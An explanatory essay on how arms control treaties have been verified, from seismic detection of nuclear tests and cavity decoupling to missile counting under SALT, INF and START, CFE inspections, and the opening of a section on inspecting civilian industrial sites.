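The 1959 figures came from Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, who drew on new underground tests in Nevada. They were badly wrong, and by the early 1970s it was clear that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that monitors could not tell apart from a 5-kiloton explosion was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but later counts give about 7,500. He had also underestimated what a dense network could detect.

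He also underestimated how strongly a Soviet test would shake the ground. He apparently used the relation m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, so magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons. At the Soviet test site in East Kazakhstan, the relation turned out to be m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so the same magnitude corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons. Seismologists had almost no data that could have corrected him, because only a handful of underground tests had taken place.

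The talks suffered another setback in 1959, when Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation put forward the idea of cavity decoupling. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock flexes without permanently deforming, and the seismic signal is much weaker. Latter calculated that the signal could be up to 300 times weaker, but a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet delegates were outraged that the Americans had spent time and money on ways to evade a treaty they said they wanted.

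According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union first offered three inspections a year in August 1960, then withdrew the offer in November 1961. It offered two or three again during the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

In 1960 the Americans had considered inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events enough to deter cheating. By that standard three inspections was not an absurd number, since it would have covered 20 to 30 percent of the 10 to 15 events they expected by 1962. Seven would have covered 47 to 70 percent. But those estimates included only events of magnitude 4.75 or more. By 1962 Washington was proposing to ban smaller tests too, and these could be hidden among many more earthquakes. The Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 but 170 above magnitude 4.0.

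The sampling formula for sites also gives the chance that inspections under each quota would have found a test. Suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always exposes a test. If one event is a test, three inspections find it 20 percent of the time and seven find it 47 percent of the time. If five are tests, the chances of finding at least one are 74 and 98 percent. A quota of three would deter a single test only if the Soviet Union stood to lose more than four times as much from exposure as it gained from an undetected test. Under a quota of seven, the loss would have to be only slightly larger than the gain. Seismology can't measure those gains and losses. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) therefore calls both quotas political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

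American officials also disagreed among themselves about inspections. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) includes the transcript of a White House meeting on 1 August 1962, when the official demand was still 12 to 20 inspections. President Kennedy said he understood that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, now thought six would be enough. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned that the Soviets could always test at smaller yields, where detection was less likely. John McCloy, who had been Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wanted no concession on the principle of inspection, because he saw the test ban partly as a precedent for later disarmament agreements, which would need inspection too.

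In 1963 Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested that the United States could accept three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union plus two that it could use only in the Kurile Islands. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* noted that 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles and 35 percent in Kamchatka, both remote areas with few military secrets. He thought this plan would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. The extra inspections would go where false alarms were most common, and a tester who wanted to disguise an explosion as an earthquake would have to test there too. The negotiators never agreed on any quota.

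Inspectors might also have looked in the wrong place. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton explosion 350 metres down in New Mexican salt. Seismologists' estimate of its location was so far off that the real site would have fallen outside the area open to inspection under rules the Soviets had proposed. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, so it would have been classified as an earthquake.

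On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests. The Soviet, American and British governments agreed on a text by 25 July. The Limited Test Ban Treaty provides for no inspections or monitoring body, because each side could use its own national technical means to look for fallout, flashes and sound waves. An underground test deep enough to trap its debris left only seismic waves to detect, and the two sides could not agree on how to check ambiguous signals.

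Verification was probably not the only obstacle to a comprehensive ban. Congress did not have enough votes for one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Underground testing did continue, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests, about one a week. The tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked, and by the late 1960s their methods were as good as Washington had wanted in 1963.

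### The International Monitoring System

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 have been certified so far. Seismic stations detect explosions underground, hydroacoustic stations detect them in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect them in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

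The seismic part has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Primary stations send data continuously to an International Data Centre, and at least three should lie within 20 degrees, about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on the continents. Software combines their signals to identify possible events, which analysts then review. Once the primary stations have detected an event, auxiliary stations supply data on request to help characterise it. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 primary stations to perform better than experts in 1960 hoped 170 stations would.

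The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says the system can detect test explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The relation between yield and magnitude for East Kazakhstan gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for a 500-tonne explosion in hard rock. This is consistent with Kitov's finding that the centre's catalogue for the region around Lop Nor is nearly complete above magnitude 4.0 and misses more and more events below it.

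The system detected all six tests that North Korea carried out and announced between 2006 and 2017, but these were fairly easy to detect. The tests all took place under one mountain, in an area with no known history of natural earthquakes in the crust, and the last had an estimated yield of 100 to 250 kilotons, according to Correio do Estado's *Testes nucleares da Coreia do Norte provocam terremotos*. These detections are weak evidence of how well the system would detect a small, muffled test in a region with frequent earthquakes.

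North Korea has also produced a false alarm. Three weeks after the sixth test, China's earthquake administration called a magnitude 3.4 tremor a "suspected explosion". The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reports that a South Korean official thought it was natural and that the CTBTO's head compared it to the cave-in after the last test. A magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nor in February 2022 was a more serious candidate for a nuclear test. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. At that size, a network with records of both can usually tell an earthquake from a test without a site visit.

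Analysts can detect smaller events at sites where they have recordings of earlier ones. They use the recorded waves of a past event as a template and search the data for similar shapes. With North Korea's 2006 test as the template, a single seismic array in Japan could detect events at that site down to magnitude 3.0 with almost no false alarms, according to *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions* (2013). Nearby stations make it possible to detect even smaller events. Researchers who used 90 templates and stations as close as 80 kilometres found 1,399 small earthquakes around the North Korean site, down to about magnitude 1.3.

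But a template works only for events close to the original event, within several kilometres for nearby stations and tens of kilometres for distant ones. The method therefore makes known test sites much more visible but helps less with unsuspected sites.

Decoupling remains the main way to keep a test below the threshold. If a cavity reduced the apparent yield tenfold, a 5-kiloton test would look like a 500-tonne one. Kitov reports that even tunnels weaken the signal by a factor of about 5 to 10, and that the Soviet Union once hid a decoupled test from seismometers outside its borders. He estimates that a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius.

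Digging such a cavity in secret is hard. In the 1960s, the United States planned one for a 100-ton shot at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 had spent more than that without starting construction. Hot gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock and expose a test that seismometers missed, although thick salt can seal the gas in. Decoupling thus weakens the seismic signal, but the excavation and containment it requires may produce other signs of a test.

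Physicists have considered monitoring nuclear explosions by detecting antineutrinos, particles from nuclear fission that pass through rock. The signal is so faint that a global detector network could cost more than a trillion dollars, according to *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2020).

The treaty has further tools for disputed or very small events, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. For that to happen, 44 named states must ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

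### The dispute over very small tests

The treaty sets no minimum yield. After reports of secret low-yield testing, a group of senior figures convened by the CTBTO (2019) restated that all signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding of the ban. Experiments that never start a chain reaction remain legal, and the United States carries them out with small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada. A forbidden test with a tiny yield could take place in the same kind of tunnel, and from outside it would be almost impossible to distinguish from a legal experiment.

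In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by decoupling. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports the details that his colleague Christopher Yeaw later gave. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and he ruled out an earthquake and mining blasts.

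China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The CTBTO first said its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below its 500-tonne threshold, and said it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The positions it gave are about 60 kilometres apart.

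Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, told NPR that the ratios of the different seismic waves are consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could not rule out a natural event. Kitov searched the data for 21 to 23 June again, using templates from 76 past events, and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most of the 30 were in places with known natural or industrial activity, and their timing suggested mining and other daytime work. Software produced the list, so analysts would still have to review the events.

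The public evidence is too weak to support Yeaw's confidence. To prove the charge, the United States would have to show that the event was an explosion and then that the explosion was nuclear. The wave ratios offer some support for the first step but none for the second, because a chemical explosion can produce the same waves. Small natural events and blasts are also so common that even a fairly accurate test for explosions will flag many events that aren't nuclear tests. Someone who already had good reason to suspect a test at Lop Nor on that date could reasonably give the signal more weight. China could still have conducted a test, because the monitoring system could easily miss a muffled one of this size.

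The alleged test would have been small. If the East Kazakhstan relation held at Lop Nor and at such low yields, magnitude 2.75 would correspond to an explosion of about 5 tonnes in solid rock. If a tunnel muffled the explosion, the yield could have been roughly 25 to 50 tonnes, and a well-built spherical cavity could hide a larger one. These figures are rough extrapolations from much larger explosions at another site. Seismic data cannot show whether such a test would matter militarily.

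The United States has since tried to improve both its sensors and its access. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as imitating the kind of test the United States accuses China of hiding. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

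In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Even if the visits go ahead, they will be most useful at places such as Lop Nor, which other countries already watch closely. For a test anywhere else, inspectors would first need a signal showing where to go.

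## How were missiles, warheads and tanks counted?

A missile silo is much easier to find than a small nuclear test. It takes months to dig, stays in one place, and looks like nothing in nature. The first agreements on strategic weapons therefore limited silos and other launchers, which satellites could count without inspectors. Later agreements covered weapons that satellites alone could not count: missiles on trucks, the warheads inside missiles, and tens of thousands of tanks and guns.

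### Launchers under SALT

In the 1960s, American satellites photographed Soviet bases to estimate the threat and plan for war. The first series, Corona, had 144 launches and returned more than 800,000 photographs by 1972 (Glaser 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*). When the SALT talks began in 1969, negotiators could use the same kind of photographs to check compliance with a treaty.

Silos suited this method well. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that a silo for the American Minuteman missile is 24 metres deep and almost 8 metres wide. Digging one leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Countries usually build silos in groups, away from cities. In 2021, analysts outside government found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Submarines hide at sea, but they are built in a few well-known halls and return to a few ports.

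In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. A freeze is easy to check by satellite because a single new excavation is enough to reveal a violation.

Missiles would have been harder to count than launchers, because a factory can make spares that are kept away from silos. Spares mattered less while silos were the main land-based launchers. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. A country in a nuclear war could hardly rely on firing a second missile from the same silo. The number of launchers was therefore a fair measure of how many missiles a country could fire at short notice, though not of how many it owned.

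SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. It set lower ceilings for missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target, including a limit of 820 launchers for land-based missiles of this kind. Satellite images could not show how many warheads were under a nose cone, so the treaty counted launchers by missile type. If a country had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every launcher for that type counted against the lower ceilings.

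This rule made flight tests important. During a test, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, which the other side can intercept. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry if doing so would impede verification. But the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that the treaty did not specify which measurements the other side needed, so the testing country decided for itself. The treaty also required a visible difference between bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles and those that could not. SALT II never entered into force, but Mayhew and colleagues report that both sides agreed to abide by it as long as the other did, until relations worsened in the mid-1980s.

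### Mobile missiles and factory gates

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-25 missile, carried by truck, and the SS-24, carried by train. Counting sites was enough to count launchers in silos but not mobile launchers, because two photographs of a truck in different places might show one launcher or two. A truck could also pick up a second missile during a war, so hidden spare missiles became a threat.

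American satellites observed Soviet missile factories only part of the time, and the pace of work made it hard to tell which departing vehicles carried missiles that a treaty would limit. Estimates of Soviet production were therefore uncertain.

The alternative was to keep accounts. If a country starts with M₀ missiles, produces P and eliminates E, it should have

M = M₀ + P − E

The INF Treaty and START I both collected evidence on M₀, P and E. The parties declared M₀ in a data exchange, and baseline inspections checked it. Inspectors at a factory gate counted P, and others watched missiles being destroyed to confirm E.

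The INF Treaty, which entered into force in 1988, required the United States to eliminate 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The two countries exchanged lists of sites and missiles, and gave notice before moving or destroying missiles. Baseline inspections checked the lists, elimination inspections confirmed the destruction, and closeout inspections confirmed that a site had stopped its former work. After that, each side had a quota of short-notice inspections, which fell from 20 a year to 15 and then 10. Glaser puts the total at about 850 inspections by 2001, when the right to inspect ended.

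A ban is easier to check than a ceiling. After the elimination period, neither country could have any missiles of the banned types, so finding one would prove a violation. Under a ceiling, a missile is suspicious only if it is missing from the list or puts the total over the limit.

But one permitted missile, the SS-25, had a first stage that closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent watch outside the plant that assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. A fence surrounded each plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile limited by the treaty had to leave through a single gate equipped with scales and measuring devices. At Votkinsk, inspectors also had an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that the missiles inside the canisters were SS-25s.

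With a gate like this, inspectors no longer had to search a country for new missiles. The gate worked because a missile stage is too big to leave a plant unnoticed and few plants could make one. The job was dull, and one American inspector quoted by the Congressional Research Service recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect.

Under START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, inspectors kept a permanent watch at factories that assembled mobile missiles. The United States never deployed any mobile missiles, but it designated its Peacekeeper missile as mobile so that Soviet inspectors could watch an American plant too. The treaty also capped mobile missiles that were not on launchers at 250, and spare launchers at 110. These caps limited how many missiles a country could legally keep ready for a sudden build-up, though the treaty could not rule out hidden ones.

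Each mobile missile had a unique serial number, which the parties entered in a shared database. They gave at least 24 hours' notice before moving a launcher to another facility. When launchers left their base for an exercise, their owner had to notify the other side within 18 hours. After the exercise, inspectors could check whether the missiles that returned were the ones that belonged at the base. These rules would have made it hard for the Soviet Union to bring hidden extra missiles to a declared base for maintenance.

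START I had twelve types of inspection. Between 45 and 165 days after it entered into force, inspectors could visit every declared facility once. After that, the 28 short-notice inspections a year consisted of:

- 15 to check updated data or visit one of a few listed "suspect sites"
- 10 to check the warheads on a missile
- 3 to check facilities that a party had removed from the list

Other inspections, such as those after exercises or the elimination of weapons, had no annual quota. Glaser counts more than 1,100 START inspections in all.

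Inspectors kept a permanent watch at the Votkinsk gate, but they could not count missiles that had left before they arrived, so any error in M₀ stayed in the total. The United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already produced and worried that some were hidden. This concern lessened over time. The Congressional Research Service notes that by 2010, any missiles hidden before START would have been old and probably poorly maintained.

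### New START and the warheads on a missile

New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were Type Two, at places such as storage and repair facilities, test ranges and former bases.

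The quota was smaller than START I's 28, but the Congressional Research Service counts 34 Russian facilities open to inspection, down from 60. A Type One inspection could also check both the list of weapons at a base and the warheads on one missile, which took separate inspections under START I. If each Type One inspection counts as two, the quota is also 28. In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17.

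New START extended unique identifiers from mobile missiles to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Without them, a country could show inspectors the same missile at two bases, or replace a declared missile with a hidden one. If inspectors at one base found an identifier that did not match the database, they would have reason to doubt the whole database, so inspecting a small random sample can deter cheating across a large force.

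The permanent watch at Votkinsk ended in December 2009. Russia had to announce new missiles before they left the plant, but Americans no longer counted them at the gate. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former State Department official, who complained that the United States had lost important requirements for inspections, telemetry and production monitoring. Critics also pointed out that Russia wrote the list of serial numbers itself, so it could in principle give two missiles the same number.

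These losses mattered less than they would have in 1990. The Soviet Union had produced dozens of missiles a year, but Russia was producing only six or seven, so P was small. The United States had also been counting the missiles for 15 years, so M₀ was fairly well known.

Under START I, the database assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that many. Inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more than that number. New START instead counted the warheads on each missile. The host country could still cover the warheads to protect secrets, but it had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could count them. If the host said that a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check with radiation detectors.

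Inspecting even ten missiles a year would probably have exposed large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and wants to hide 300 extra warheads. If it puts three extra warheads on each overloaded missile, it must overload 100 missiles. By the sampling formula, ten random inspections would then have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the country hides only 45 warheads, on 15 missiles, the chance is 40 percent in one year and 79 percent over three. These figures assume that the country cannot remove warheads between the announcement and the inspection.

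Mobile launchers were harder to count. Morić and Korda report that a host had one hour to stop movement at a base, which was often long enough for Russia to drive them out.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more and in peacetime usually carries none. Morić and Korda give the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of 1,770 deployed American warheads and 1,718 Russian ones. Both are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the counting rule mostly left out, so they don't show that either side cheated.

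Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, accusing the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. In January 2025, the State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, which left open the possibility of a small excess. The treaty expired in February 2026.

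### Why nobody counted stored warheads

None of these treaties limited warheads in storage or warheads for short-range weapons. Morić and Korda cite estimates that the United States has about 200 short-range nuclear weapons and Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Successive American governments have wanted a treaty that covers these weapons.

Satellites can find the storage bunkers but cannot count the warheads in them. A warhead is about as tall as a person, can be stored without a launcher, and gives off no signal that a satellite could detect. Under New START, inspectors could count the objects on a missile without looking at them closely, because almost anything there was either a warhead or a declared decoy. In a bunker, a covered object could be a warhead, a training model or an empty container.

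Inspectors could measure radiation to check whether an object is a real warhead, but detailed measurements can reveal the warhead's design. A simpler measurement that reveals nothing secret may be easier to pass with a fake. Governments would also have to agree on when a partly dismantled warhead stops counting as one.

The accounting equation doesn't solve the problem either, because weapon states produced warheads and nuclear material for decades without international monitoring, so inspectors have no reliable M₀. Göttsche and Glaser, in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, consider it essential to reconstruct how these states produced their nuclear material, but say the methods need to be developed further and demonstrated.

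The same volume proposes monitoring all warheads in three stages. In the first, inspectors would confirm that sites meant to have no warheads have none. In the second, they would get limited access but still not measure warheads, which they would do only in the third. The volume suggests that governments might accept deep cuts without ever reaching the third stage.

The absence of warheads is easier to check because inspectors do not need to learn anything about a weapon's design. In March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Swiss army held a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. Inspectors measured neutrons and gamma rays to look for signs of nuclear material, without recording detailed spectra or storing data. But even if inspectors confirmed that every site they visited was empty, they would not know how many warheads were elsewhere.

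Earlier treaties avoided these problems by counting only what a country could fire quickly. Both countries were therefore free to store warheads they had taken off their missiles, and either could put hundreds back on.

### Tanks and guns in Europe

NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It covered far more weapons and applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists ceilings for each bloc of 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The ceiling for armoured combat vehicles was also in the tens of thousands.

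A tank is easy to see in the open, but it fits in a shed, can drive away under its own power, and looks like thousands of others. No inspection system could follow each one from factory to scrapyard, as START did with mobile missiles. The CFE Treaty instead counted the places that held weapons, which its *Protocol on Inspection* calls "objects of verification".

Most objects of verification were military units, such as regiments, air wings or independent battalions, with weapons the treaty limited. Storage sites, repair units, training centres and airfields could also qualify. An airfield counted if at least six combat aircraft or helicopters regularly operated from it, and a training centre counted if it used at least 30 limited weapons or more than 12 of one kind. A declared site contained one or more of these objects, and each object visited used up one inspection, so visiting two regiments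 at the same barracks used up two.

Each country had to accept a number of inspections equal to a share of its objects. The table shows the share in each period and the resulting number of inspections for a country with 400 objects.

| Period | Share of objects | Inspections of 400 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 80 |
| Each year of the three-year reductions | 10% | 40 |
| 120 days after the reductions | 20% | 80 |
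| Each later year | 15% | 60 |

The share was highest when inspectors needed to check the starting figures and, later, the result. It was lower during the reductions because inspectors could also watch weapons being destroyed, and those visits had no quota and could not be refused.

New START's quota was a fixed number, so closing bases left more inspections for each remaining one. The CFE Treaty instead set the quota at 15 percent of a country's objects each year, so a country that halved its objects would also halve the number of inspections it had to accept. A share made more sense among more than 20 countries with armies of very different sizes, because a fixed number high enough for the Soviet Union would have been far too high for Luxembourg. Every country still had to accept at least one inspection a year.

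Under a proportional quota, the chance of finding a violation also stays almost constant as the army grows, provided the number of violating units stays the same. If inspectors visit a share f of all units and r units are in violation, the chance of visiting at least one violating unit is approximately 1 − (1 − f)^r. When f is 15 percent, that chance is 15 percent if one unit is in violation and about 96 percent if 20 are.

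Inspecting a small share of sites each year is probably enough for tanks. To exceed its ceiling by 10 percent, a bloc would need 2,000 extra tanks. If it hid 100 at each of 20 declared units, inspectors would almost certainly visit one of those units within a year. A single regiment with 100 extra tanks might escape notice for years, but it would put the bloc only 0.5 percent over the ceiling. Nuclear forces need a larger share of sites inspected because a violation at one base could matter much more. Under New START, 18 inspections a year could cover more than half of Russia's 34 facilities.

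A country could slightly change its inspection quota by how it counted its units. An *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* notes that battalions within 15 kilometres of each other or of their headquarters did not have to count as separate objects. Grouping them reduced the number of inspections, but each inspection could then cover more weapons.

To look for tanks at undeclared sites, inspectors could demand a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometres. In the long run, challenge inspections could make up to 23 percent of the inspections a country had to accept on its territory, or 13 out of a quota of 60. The country could refuse a challenge inspection, but refusing would raise suspicion.

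### Weapons outside the count

The first major CFE disputes were about where equipment was and who it belonged to. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, so neither the ceilings nor the inspections applied to them. Western governments objected that the weapons still existed and could be brought back. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them.

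The Soviet Union also reassigned army divisions to coastal defence and the naval infantry, and claimed that their weapons no longer counted. The other signatories disagreed, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to offset the weapons with other reductions. The treaty treated these forces differently only for inspections. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* states that weapons in the naval infantry counted towards the ceilings, but the units holding them were not objects of verification. Inspectors could visit these units only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse.

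Both disputes were about what the treaty covered. Satellites and spies could follow such large movements, and the Soviet Union did not deny the main facts, so a larger quota would not have settled either dispute.

The reductions went fairly well. By March 1995, NATO countries had completed 90 percent of the cuts due that November and the eastern group 70 percent, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Germany met much of its obligation by selling weapons or giving them to NATO allies, which was legal but did not destroy the weapons.

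Russia suspended its participation in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty in December 2007, during a dispute over NATO enlargement, limits on its forces near its borders and its troops in Georgia and Moldova. Inspectors immediately lost access to Russian units. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended their own participation. A larger or differently designed inspection quota could not have prevented this.

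### The alleged INF violation

The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missiles, and only a limited number of bases and factories had ever handled them, so it should have been much easier to verify. Yet in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729.

The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia first tested the 9M729 this way, and then tested it from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Each test would have looked legal on its own, but by his account the two together gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

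Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a 9M729 canister near Moscow, but the United States declined to attend. A static display could not establish the missile's range, which depends on things like fuel and engine performance that outsiders cannot see. Among other complaints, Russia said that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

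The case shows that having few sites is not enough for verification. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Before then, inspectors could visit only the bases and support facilities on the treaty's lists and watch the gate of the plant at Votkinsk. That plant assembled ballistic missiles, so they would not have seen a cruise missile built elsewhere. The main difficulty was telling legal cruise missiles from illegal ones, because the two can look alike and fly from the same test site.

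If the American account is right, intelligence detected the violation, but only by connecting several tests. The United States published little of its evidence, so others found the claim hard to judge. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the treaty's collapse that governments should raise doubts about compliance early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public. This might have helped, though Russia would have had to admit to the missile or give it up.

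### Satellites instead of inspectors

In a report from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, Morić and Korda propose relying on satellites again, because New START has ended and Russia opposes regular inspections. Their proposal would keep the treaty's limits and revive its data exchanges and notifications. Each country would also have to actively help the other monitor it by satellite, which they call "cooperative technical means".

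To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door while a satellite passed overhead. The host would also open the hatches of submarines in port. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large codes that a satellite could read. The simplest way to count warheads would be to assign a fixed number to each type of missile, as START I did. Or the host could take the nose cone off a chosen missile so that the inspecting country could count the warheads underneath by satellite.

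Satellites can now do part of this. Pictures with a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres can show an open silo door, and those with a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres can show the vehicles needed to load a missile. The best commercial pictures have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. A picture that President Trump posted in 2019 showed that American spy satellites achieve 10 centimetres or better. Radar satellites can work at night and through clouds. Loading a missile takes about 12 hours, so a country would need to observe each silo more than once every 12 hours to catch an unannounced loading.

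Looking into silos to check for missiles is less reliable. In one commercial satellite image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or protective seals. Better satellites would help, but a host could still put an inflatable decoy in an empty silo or cover a real missile. The host could make checking easier by painting missiles in distinctive colours or placing radar reflectors in empty silos, but these measures help only if the host is honest.

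The warhead count has a similar weakness. A satellite cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a dummy, so the count gives only an upper limit for that missile. This is acceptable if the aim is to prevent a country from having too many warheads. The greater risk is that the host removes extra warheads before the satellite arrives, since the inspecting country has no one on site to watch the missile until then. Morić and Korda would keep the notice short, and they think large-scale deception would be difficult.

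Morić and Korda suggest monitoring stored warheads by watching the access roads. Analysts can compare two radar images to detect tyre tracks and other small changes to the ground. The host could lay metal chains across the roads so that passing trucks would move them, or put concrete blocks in front of the bunkers so that nobody could remove warheads without heavy equipment. Neither measure would reveal how many warheads are inside, and they accept that satellites would miss some movements of small numbers of weapons.

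The State Department's assessment of January 2025 shows that the United States could still rule out large violations years after its inspectors had left. Morić and Korda cite it as evidence that remote monitoring works without inspections, but the department's analysts also had intelligence from other sources and knew the Russian arsenal from decades of inspections and data exchanges. That knowledge will become less useful as Russia introduces new weapons. Morić and Korda themselves expect that satellites would at first be less likely than inspections to detect violations.

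The satellites also need protection from interference. During the debate over New START, Krepon, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, warned that without the treaty, only older treaties that Moscow might leave would ban interference with monitoring satellites. The INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and New START all contained such a ban, and none of them now binds Russia. An agreement that relied only on satellites would be especially vulnerable to jamming or concealment.

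Governments would still have to cooperate under the proposal. Russia would have to open silos on request, mark its launchers and resume the data exchanges it suspended in 2023. Morić and Korda argue that this would do Russia little political harm because no foreigners would enter its bases. That may be too optimistic, since Putin objected that Americans would gain access to nuclear facilities while trying to defeat Russia, and satellite images are also a form of access.

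Glaser describes an option between satellites and ordinary inspections, in which the host's staff would carry out the inspection with cameras while foreign inspectors directed them remotely. This would cost less and reveal fewer secrets, but the inspectors would need proof that the pictures were live and came from the right place. Morić and Korda would also allow inspectors to return later, starting at sites that a country has declared free of nuclear weapons, where there should be little to hide.

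## How are thousands of civilian industrial sites inspected?

In the nuclear, chemical and biological industries, permitted and forbidden work can use the same plants. An extra steel tank at a chemical works, unlike an extra missile at a base, is usually not a violation. Inspectors therefore have to find out what a plant makes, how much it makes, and where the product goes.

Three regimes deal with this problem, with very different resources. The IAEA checks civil nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors.

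In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller locations, an average of about 2.3 per site. The total for 2025 was nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). NEI Magazine reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which means about 38 inspectors were in the field on an average day.

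The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. The table compares the three regimes, with rounded budgets for the mid-2020s.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
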